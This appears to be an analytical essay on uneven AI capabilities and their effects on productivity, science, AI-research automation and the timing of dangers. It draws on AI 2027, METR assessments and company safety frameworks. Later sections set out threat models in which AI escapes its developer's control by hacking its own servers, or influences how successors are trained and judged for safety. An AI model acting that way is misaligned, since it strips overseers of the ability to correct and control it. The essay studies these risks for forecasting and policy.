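The evidence is weaker than random assignment would have given, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. They may have done so just as they were starting something ambitious, although similar tests on non-AI coding tools and the absence of diverging trends beforehand make this less likely. Counting releases also misses improvements within them, and the data leave out most software that companies build for internal use. But the pattern continues in four app marketplaces. Most had more new apps from mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had not found them yet.

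### Ideas that wait for experiments

Scientists describe a similar queue in work done further from the computer. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and United Kingdom for *AI in Science* and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If researchers working a 40-hour week put seven saved hours back into the same work, they could do about 21% more of it.

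Not all of the extra work turns into results. About 44% of respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, over the previous two years, and about 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

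These answers are scientists' own impressions, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI. The survey also had no comparison group, so a shortage of laboratory staff or funding could have lengthened some of the queues. The answers do fit what is known about the work. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

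Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines about 207,000 research sessions with an economic model to estimate how much AI's effect could differ between fields. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), research output in computational fields would roughly double with current AI and could rise as much as 16-fold, while laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. The higher figure assumes that AI does every non-physical step, and both figures are scenarios, not forecasts. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold limit would correspond to a field where AI can't do about 6% of the work. If half of a biologist's work has to happen at the bench, the limit is twofold, however well AI reasons about biology.

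Scientists also don't necessarily use AI where it would help most. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Faster literature reviews do little to speed up research when the slow step is an experiment, such as growing cells.

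### Whether uneven AI complements workers and even AI replaces them

Morris and colleagues suggest that jaggedness could be an early sign of how AI will affect employment. Highly jagged AI would tend to complement workers, because people would keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. Smoother AI would have little effect on jobs until it offered better value than people, and could then replace them quickly and wholesale. They have not tested this hypothesis.

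Software provides some evidence that people are still needed. AI is much better at coding than at finishing and maintaining a product, and human effort still limits releases. But Demirer and colleagues measured what developers produced, not how many developers firms employed or what they paid them, so the study doesn't show whether AI leaves developers better off.

Uneven technology can also eliminate a job that lies entirely within its strengths. Mechanical telephone switches only connected calls, yet the number of operators fell sharply as American cities adopted them between 1910 and 1940. The switches complemented other workers, and telephone companies took on more electrical engineers, mechanics and managers over the same period. For AI, too, the effect on a particular worker depends on whether the job contains an essential task that AI cannot do, which a jaggedness index for the whole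 system cannot show. Morris and colleagues partly agree. They expect that AI with the right spikes could replace labour in some sectors before reaching expert level everywhere, provided its floor is high enough.

No AI has yet been equally capable across domains, so nobody can observe the economic effects of such an AI. Research summarised on MIT Sloan's *Productivity* page found AI improving broadly across many workplace tasks rather than in sudden shocks, which would give companies and workers time to prepare. However, Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when the quality of AI rises smoothly, because automating one task changes the value of automating the next.

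AI that is equally capable in every domain might not replace all workers at once. If it cost $30 an hour to do any office job, it would undercut an analyst who earns $60 an hour, but it would not undercut a clerk who earns $15 until its cost fell below that wage. Regulation and the consequences of errors also differ between jobs, which would spread replacement over a longer period. The UK's two scenarios with a capability score of 3 have very different levels of unemployment, partly because adoption differs.

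The hypothesis is probably more useful as a claim about which workers are affected at the same time. Under either kind of AI, an O-ring job can go quickly from assisted to automated once AI can do its hardest task. With uneven AI, this happens to different occupations at different times because their hardest tasks differ, so a displaced programmer might retrain for work that AI still does poorly. With smooth AI, many occupations would reach that point closer together in time, leaving displaced workers fewer occupations to move into.

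### How firms work around gaps

A weak capability limits output less if a firm can rearrange the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a series of steps that firms can group into jobs in different ways. AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. Suppose it does the first and third steps of a report well, but a person needs five extra minutes at the end to fix its work on the second. If handing the second step to a person and back takes ten minutes, the firm saves time by letting AI do all three. AI can therefore take over a step that a person does better.

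Firms can also move people to the bottleneck. Demirer told Eastwood that companies should shrink coding teams and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. Estimates from workplaces that have not yet done this may understate what today's AI could produce. The calculation behind the elasticity of 0.25 holds human effort at the later stages fixed, although in practice developers would shift their time.

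The growth model's calculation for cognitive work leaves out the same adjustment. Its 19% gain assumes that the rest of the economy stays the same, so it excludes anything the displaced office workers go on to produce. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs, produced as much there per dollar of their old pay as the people already doing those jobs, and had no extra machines to work with, the gain would be about 48%. This figure is optimistic for the short run, since few accountants could quickly become electricians. It is still far below the explosive growth that some AI researchers expect, which suggests that the weak-link argument still holds, though less strongly, when displaced workers change jobs.

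### What happens when a gap closes

In all these models, the limit on output rises fastest as AI's share of the work nears 100%. The table shows how many times output multiplies if AI does a given share of the work infinitely fast. Under Amdahl's law, people spend all the time they save on the remaining work, whereas the growth formula holds their effort on that work fixed.

| Share of work AI does | Amdahl's law | Growth formula with σ = 0.3 |
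|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

By Amdahl's law, raising the share of work that AI automates from 50% to 80% adds 3 to the productivity multiple, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 80. A modest economic effect today is therefore poor evidence that the effect will stay modest. If developers concentrate on whatever is holding AI back, as Mollick's account of reverse salients suggests, years of progress in other capabilities could raise output almost at once.

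One Useful Thing describes a case close to this point. Researchers used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence. The system did in two days what would normally take about 12 years of work. It could not open supplementary files or email the original researchers for unpublished data. These failures caused less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to deal with them. Access to files and an email account could remove much of the remaining need for that expert, and providing it requires no great advance in reasoning.

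The delayed effect may be larger in science. Scientists already have backlogs of written hypotheses, so laboratory robots that could test them cheaply would have years of work waiting. Those hypotheses may be less valuable than the ones already tested, since scientists presumably test the most promising ideas first. Many of the ideas that passed would then face a bottleneck that has little to do with AI's abilities. Clinical trials need patients, who take time to recruit, treat and monitor, and regulators require people to review the applications. Ten times as many good drug candidates would mean a longer queue for trials unless the trial and approval processes changed.

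## What happens if AI research is automated first

If AI became good enough at AI research, it could work out how to train AI for law, medicine or robotics, and developers might not have to fix every weak capability themselves. Strength in one domain would then lead to progress in the others. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a month-by-month story. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because automating more of that work lets it pull ahead of its rivals faster.

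### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The story reaches four milestones within nine months.

| Milestone | What AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
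| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster AI makes the work between milestones. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Those weeks include the time its experiments take to run. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, then 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September.

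Better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress and more computing power for the other half. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate while the multiplier is m, AI as a whole improves

(m + 1) / 2

times as fast as usual. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which the scenario rounds to about 5. The multiplier is also relative to what people would have achieved. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten years, a multiplier of 100 would take OpenBrain to the same limits in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

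The scenario's estimates of research speed already account for bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 top human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because research needs more than code. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. Algorithmic progress still speeds up by a factor of no more than 50, because OpenBrain is short of computing power for experiments.

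### Separate skills on a single clock

A panel beside the story rates hacking, coding, politics, robotics and other skills separately, and the systems in the story are also uneven. Agent-1, the model of early 2026, solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly but is bad at video games it hasn't played before. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste, the sense of what to study next, is only as good as that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. Even in June, with coding fully automated, removing the human researchers would halve the speed of research.

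The dates, however, come from one chain of calculations. For each step between milestones, the team estimated how long people alone would take to make the necessary software improvements, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. If people needed four years for a step and AI made the work 10 times faster on average, the step would take just under five months. The calculation doesn't use ratings for politics or robotics. The team also thinks progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the milestones would come in the same order, but the nine months between the first and last would stretch to nearly four years.

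The step from November to December requires the most progress in domains other than AI research. Within about a month, AI that is vastly better than people at AI research becomes much better than people at every cognitive task, including law, medicine and negotiation. This isn't absurd by the story's own numbers, because a month at a multiplier of 50 contains about four years of algorithmic progress. But it works only if a lack of better algorithms is what limits AI in those fields. The definition of superintelligence doesn't include physical skill, so superintelligence could arrive on schedule even if robots had barely improved.

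AI 2027 describes how progress spreads from coding to other skills. Once AI has taken over coding, OpenBrain quickly builds training environments for Agent-3's weak skills, such as research taste and large-scale coordination. Its models also become good enough at judging subjective work that training no longer needs a program to check every answer. Without models that can judge such work, OpenBrain could have a superhuman coder years before it had a good negotiator.

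### How the predictions have fared

The team compared its predictions for 2025 with events in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Coding time horizon at 80% reliability | Two curves, one of which contained an error | 1.04 times the pace of the correct curve, 0.66 times that of the faulty one |
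| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | A rising multiplier | Behind schedule |
| Computing power | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, with doubts about the largest training run |

Outside these measures, AI gave human hackers strong help, though it was unclear how well it could hack alone. Its ability to assist with biological weapons seemed on track. AI helped a lot with coding but much less with other parts of AI research. None of the measures covers politics or robotics.

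The AI Futures Project combined its quantitative results into one figure and concluded that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. At 65%, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Applying one rate to the whole scenario slows every part of it equally, although the coding benchmark had made only about a fifth of its predicted gain and revenue was ahead of schedule.

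The AI Futures Project released a revised forecasting model on 31 December 2025. Its coding milestone is the "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model places this milestone at a certain level of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute corresponds to the water level in Moravec's flood metaphor, and the automated coder is one of the thresholds the water reaches.

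Later revisions changed the estimates of how fast the level rises and where the threshold lies. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, in part because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

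Nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) added two other ways to set the threshold. One uses revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method extrapolates from the time uplift minus 1 takes to double. If uplift were 2 today and the excess over 1 doubled every six months, uplift would be 3 in six months, 5 in a year and 9 in 18 months. Time horizons, revenue and uplift may all help predict when coding will be automated, but they can predict when household robots will arrive only if robotics follows coding in a fixed way.

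### Whether better coding makes research faster

The argument depends on coding skill turning into research skill. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 it produced about eight times as much code as before. METR's Thomas Kwa considered the implications in a note that some of his colleagues disagree with. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could at most double the other work, so the amount of code would at most double too. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the rest of the work isn't such a strict limit or that much of the extra code adds little. One commenter on Kwa's note describes an example of the second possibility, in which a team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

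AI research is easier to automate than most sciences because an experiment on a small model can finish in hours and give a numerical result. Research taste is harder to train, and AI did badly on METR's November tests of judgement, but AI can still speed up research a great deal while people choose what to study.

The strongest evidence that AI has sped up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible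 for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), even though it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Because computing power supplies part of the progress, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally,

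progress on algorithms ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but such reports can be wrong. Developers in the 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when they were actually slower.

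Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but experiment compute is separate. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to increase experiment compute in proportion, and that accounting for this increase cuts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress then takes about 7.4 times the labour if experiment compute is unchanged, but only three times the labour if it triples too. The correction is plausible, though Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives.

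The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and METR gets only 1.4 times when it includes every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that progress in released models alone could look like a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, while unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

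Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reached a different conclusion about the lab's own work. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components with people still involved. Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of the models between 13 October and 18 November.

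Both accounts can be true, because AI can help a company prepare and debug models, and so release them more often, without making the underlying capability rise any faster. A company also has some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to play it up in an interview about new products. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people, and he gave no figure to compare with METR's. The October finding is therefore better evidence of the size of the effect at Google, but the November remarks are a reason to measure it again.

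METR's assessment led the AI 2027 team to make its largest forecast revision to date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if METR is right, AI is accelerating research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, the whole team thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

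Yet coding itself may be behind the scenario. The February grading put a central AI 2027 path at an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam's reconstruction gives 26.7 hours for 1 September. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's 50% horizon does, it will be about 58 hours at the end of the year and will reach 120 hours nearly four months later than in the scenario. Both comparisons are rough, but one puts progress five months ahead of the scenario and the other puts it about four months behind, so a single pace doesn't fit both, even though both measure the work that the scenario follows most closely.

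### Why acceleration widens the gaps at first

For the argument to hold, faster research also has to improve AI in other domains. It could do so even if skills don't carry over automatically, as they often didn't in the transfer experiments, because automated researchers could build a separate dataset, grader and training method for each field. How much this helps depends on how much slow research was limiting progress in that field.

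The table applies Amdahl's law to three domains, using invented figures for how much of the time needed for progress in each is spent on AI research. The rest is spent on things that research does not speed up, such as recording robots at work or waiting for patients to recover.

| Speed of AI research | Domain 95% dependent on it | Domain 70% dependent | Domain 40% dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
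| 10 times | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 times | 14.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Programming might belong in the first column and household robotics in the last. Suppose both were ten years from some milestone at the old pace. With research ten times as fast, programming would get there in about a year and a half and robotics in 6.4 years. The faster research would put almost five years between two milestones that would otherwise have arrived together.

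Speeding up research even further hardly helps robotics. Going from 10 to 50 times the old research speed saves about four months, because almost all the remaining time goes into physical work. Reducing the need for physical work helps far more. If better simulators or more efficient learning raised the share of robotics work that depends on research speed from 40% to 90%, robotics would progress 5.3 times as fast with research at only 10 times its old speed. A company could also shorten the physical part by buying more robots and recording them all at once. Similarly, OpenBrain spends billions paying people to record themselves doing long tasks.

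*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding is about AI research, and the scores behind it come largely from tasks with clear answers. Faster progress on such tasks doesn't show that robots are learning housework faster or that AI is getting better at negotiating.

Competition for computing power could delay the benefits further. In June 2027 of the story, OpenBrain uses 25% of its compute for experiments and 6% to run its automated researchers, and compute limits its overall progress. Every experiment on robot learning would replace one that might speed up AI research. A company in a race has a strong incentive to favor experiments that speed up AI research, and Cotra has worried that real developers would do the same.

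Faster AI research can reverse the order of milestones. Suppose that at the old pace, household robots were eight years away and a fully competent AI lawyer twelve. If AI research accounts for 40% of the remaining time for the robots and 80% for the lawyer, making it ten times faster means the lawyer arrives in 3.4 years and the robots in 5.1. A set of scenarios with a single pace parameter would make both dates earlier but keep the robots first. To show the reversal, the scenarios need separate rates for research and for work in the physical world.

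## Which dangers arrive before general human-level AI

The order in which AI gains capabilities affects the order in which dangers arrive. If AI masters hacking years before persuasion, a government's first AI emergency will probably involve its computer networks, whereas if persuasion comes first, it may involve an election. Other dangers require several strong capabilities at once, so slow progress in one can delay them for years.

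### The first capability and the last

Let t_i be the year in which AI becomes good enough at capability i to contribute to some harm. If any one of n capabilities is enough, the harm becomes possible in year

T = min(t_1, t_2, …, t_n)

If the harm needs all of them together, it becomes possible in year

T = max(t_1, t_2, …, t_n)

Many harms combine the two cases, because each harm can happen by several routes and each route needs its own set of capabilities. A route opens when the last capability in its set arrives, and the harm becomes possible when the first route opens.

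A hypothetical example links four AI capabilities to three harms. Attackers can disrupt an election with AI that is good at either hacking or persuasion. A hostile state can build a new weapon once AI has the scientific skill to design it. An AI can escape its developer's control only if it is good at both hacking and long-range planning.

| Scenario | Hacking | Persuasion | Planning | Science (new weapon) | Election disrupted | Control lost | All four capabilities |
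|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2028 | 2032 | 2034 |
| Single level at half pace from 2026 | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 | 2042 | 2030 | 2038 | 2042 |
| Separate tracks, planning late | 2027 | 2031 | 2035 | 2031 | 2027 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Separate tracks, hacking late | 2035 | 2028 | 2029 | 2032 | 2028 | 2035 | 2035 |

In both single-level scenarios, loss of control becomes possible before the new weapon does, but in both scenarios with separate tracks, the weapon comes first by three or four years. The election is at risk at about the same time in the last two rows, but for different reasons. Securing the voting systems would help a lot if hacking came early, but very little if persuasion did.

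The average arrival date of the four capabilities is 2031 in every row except the half-pace one. If all four arrive together in 2031, all three harms become possible that year. If their arrivals are spread out and planning comes late, the threat to the election comes in 2027, and loss of control does not become possible until 2035. An average capability level would not distinguish these futures.

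If AGI means that AI has reached human level in every domain the definition covers, then any danger that requires only human-level skill in those domains must arrive no later than AGI. Dangers that require superhuman skill could arrive later, as could those that require capable robots if the definition leaves out physical work. Once a danger exists, the harm may still happen much later or never, because somebody has to attempt it and the defences have to fail.

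### How companies divide up the dangers

The leading AI companies already set danger thresholds by domain. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each critical level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause harm by one of those paths. A model that lacks any of these capabilities has not reached the level, however good it is at the rest.

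OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has top tiers that a model can reach in either of two ways. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
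| Chemical and biological weapons | Three tiers, which also cover nuclear and radiological threats | An early and a critical level, which also cover nuclear and radiological threats | Separate thresholds for known and new weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | One critical level | No threshold in its scaling policy |
| Automated AI research | A tracked category | Two critical levels, for acceleration and full automation | One threshold, which also covers research in fields such as energy and robotics |
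| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | An early level for stealth and awareness of its situation | A threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
| Persuasion and manipulation | A risk category with no tiers | An exploratory critical level | No threshold in its scaling policy |

The companies' thresholds refer to different scales of harm. Under OpenAI's governance framework, a single incident is severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophes on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic deals with lesser harms elsewhere. The two empty cells in Anthropic's column therefore don't mean that the company ignores hacking or manipulation.

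The companies disagree most about persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The later *Preparedness Framework* tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion probably fits the last criterion least well, since propaganda usually works gradually and opponents can answer it.

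Google DeepMind also thinks that manipulation is slower to cause harm and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It uses these points to argue against very costly security, but not against having a threshold. It added the manipulation category in September 2025 and told Axios that it had developed new tests for it, according to *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

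OpenAI's governance framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, once again lists manipulation as a risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for influence campaigns, which may be visible only when many accounts act together, but it leaves OpenAI without a defined level of persuasiveness that would call for stronger safeguards before a release. Developers can make models more persuasive through targeted training, without needing a more capable model, so dangerous persuasion could arrive before general human-level AI, and these frameworks are least prepared for that scenario.

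Google DeepMind's recommended protections against theft also vary by domain. They are roughly the same for models that reach its critical levels for weapons, hacking or manipulation, stronger for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and stronger still for models that fully automate it. Someone who stole a model that could automate AI research could use it to develop the other dangerous capabilities. Anthropic likewise warns that automated AI research alone could make all its other listed threats develop very quickly. In the invented example, that would make every date earlier and shorten the time between dangers.

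### One model with two sets of safeguards

Companies can also give different users different capabilities from the same model. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through a separate programme for each field.

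Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes an earlier version of these safeguards. When someone sent Fable 5 a high-risk request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacked the reasoning ability to fulfil it. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic also planned to let selected biologists use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, while keeping the cyber ones.

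Anthropic has loosened safeguards in one domain without changing the others. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but it continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The change gave the public access to more of the model's existing biology knowledge without making the model better at biology.

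A scenario therefore needs to separate what AI can do from what different people can do with it. The UK scenarios have an axis for access, but they give each future one access score for all domains. That score can't describe a world in which anyone can use the best AI for programming, but only approved laboratories can use it for virology and only approved defenders can use it to look for security flaws. These restrictions depend on the safeguards holding and on nobody stealing the model. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model's full abilities in every domain.

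### Hacking came early

Events in 2026 suggest that dangerous cyber capability has arrived well before general human-level AI. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations in April, then released Fable publicly in June while keeping Mythos restricted over cybersecurity concerns. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.8 scored 40% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, the Mythos preview scored 69% and Mythos 5 scored 78%.

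OpenAI reached a similar point with Astra, then an unreleased model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it reported significant advances in coding and cybersecurity and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. This conclusion does not show that Astra had the capability. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

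Two leading developers independently found their models' cyber skills worrying enough to act on or announce, though neither company's evidence measures how much damage the models would do to a well-defended organisation. Newer models from both companies still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an ordinary employee.

The AI 2027 team expected AI to frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives three reasons: AI was improving especially quickly at coding, hacking requires no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Governments would then come under intense pressure to intervene, and some rules might be in place by the time AI mastered biological weapons.

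The first reason has held up well, since OpenAI reported gains in coding and cybersecurity together. The prediction about government is also partly right, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to cyber defenders in partnership with the US government. But OpenAI's 2023 framework already covered biological weapons, and Anthropic's main protections against misuse, called ASL-3, target chemical and biological weapons. The Government Office for Science, citing a 2025 Anthropic announcement, reports that AI had already crossed critical thresholds for severe misuse that year. Such company frameworks later became a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2026 evidence therefore supports the prediction that hacking would cause great alarm early, but not the idea that biosafety rules would have to come after that alarm.

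AI 2027 includes a forecast of hacking ability, but the later part of that forecast depends heavily on the pace of AI research. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) measures this ability by a hacking horizon, a time horizon measured against a team of five top professionals. He forecasts 5 hours for December 2026, 400 hours for August 2027 and 200,000 hours for December 2027. The early figures draw on a benchmark of 40 hacking competition problems. Once AI solves them all, Dean extrapolates using the AI R&D progress multiplier, which he assumes is highly correlated with hacking skill. The scenario therefore can't show either hacking or AI research speeding up without the other.

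In Dean's forecast, an AI could take control of its own servers before it becomes superintelligent. Ten people at a 2025 forecasting session estimated that doing so from inside a well-protected data centre would require a hacking horizon of roughly a year of working time. The leading company's AI reaches that level around October 2027 in the scenario, two months before it outperforms people at every cognitive task. These estimates are weak evidence for the exact level, but they show how progress in a single domain could bring forward a danger that people usually associate with superintelligence.

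### Whether uneven AI is safer

Morris and colleagues give reasons why highly jagged AI could be either safer or more dangerous than AI with more even capabilities. It may be a specialist that can't carry out a plan across several domains without people to fill the gaps. Those people could notice what it was doing and stop it, so it would arguably be less likely to escape human control. But it could also combine superhuman skill in a narrow field with too little common sense to use that skill safely, and it might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend.

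The first argument is strongest for harms that AI has to cause by itself. In the example with late planning, AI is excellent at hacking from 2027 but can't escape control until 2035. That delay offers no protection if a person supplies the missing ability. A criminal gang can choose the target, plan the operation and decide what to do with the stolen data, leaving AI to do the hacking, so the relevant date for that kind of attack is 2027. People who want to prevent harm can also make AI safer by filling gaps in its abilities.

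When one capability arrives late, the others also have more time to improve. By the time planning arrives in 2035, AI has had eight years of further progress in hacking, compared with four in the faster single-level scenario. A sudden fix for one weakness, like those Mollick describes, could then turn a specialist that depends on people into a system with extreme skill and no obvious gap. Developers who had relied on that weakness for safety would have little time to find another safeguard.

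Loss of control may not require broad capabilities. An AI could meet Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI with only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge, if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic's most immediate concern is that AI used within AI companies could influence how developers train its successors or judge their safety. People decide how much access to give an AI, so the final condition could be met when a manager decides to stop checking its work.

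Poor judgement can also limit the damage AI does. An agent that misunderstands its surroundings may give itself away or fail halfway through. The danger depends largely on which weaknesses accompany which strengths. Morris and colleagues compare a model that is very persuasive but often wrong with one that is very good at hacking but easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards. The first could mislead the people who trust it, while the second would be more useful to criminals. Both could have the same score on a jaggedness index. The researchers call for experiments on how measures of jaggedness relate to real harms. Until those are done, the claim that jagged AI is safer is too broad to build into a scenario.

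### Whether to watch for AGI

The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the threshold of AGI. It points out that AGI has no precise, agreed definition and that AI could transform society well before anyone reaches it. It expects that within the next few years AI will approach human-level performance in some strategically important domains before others.

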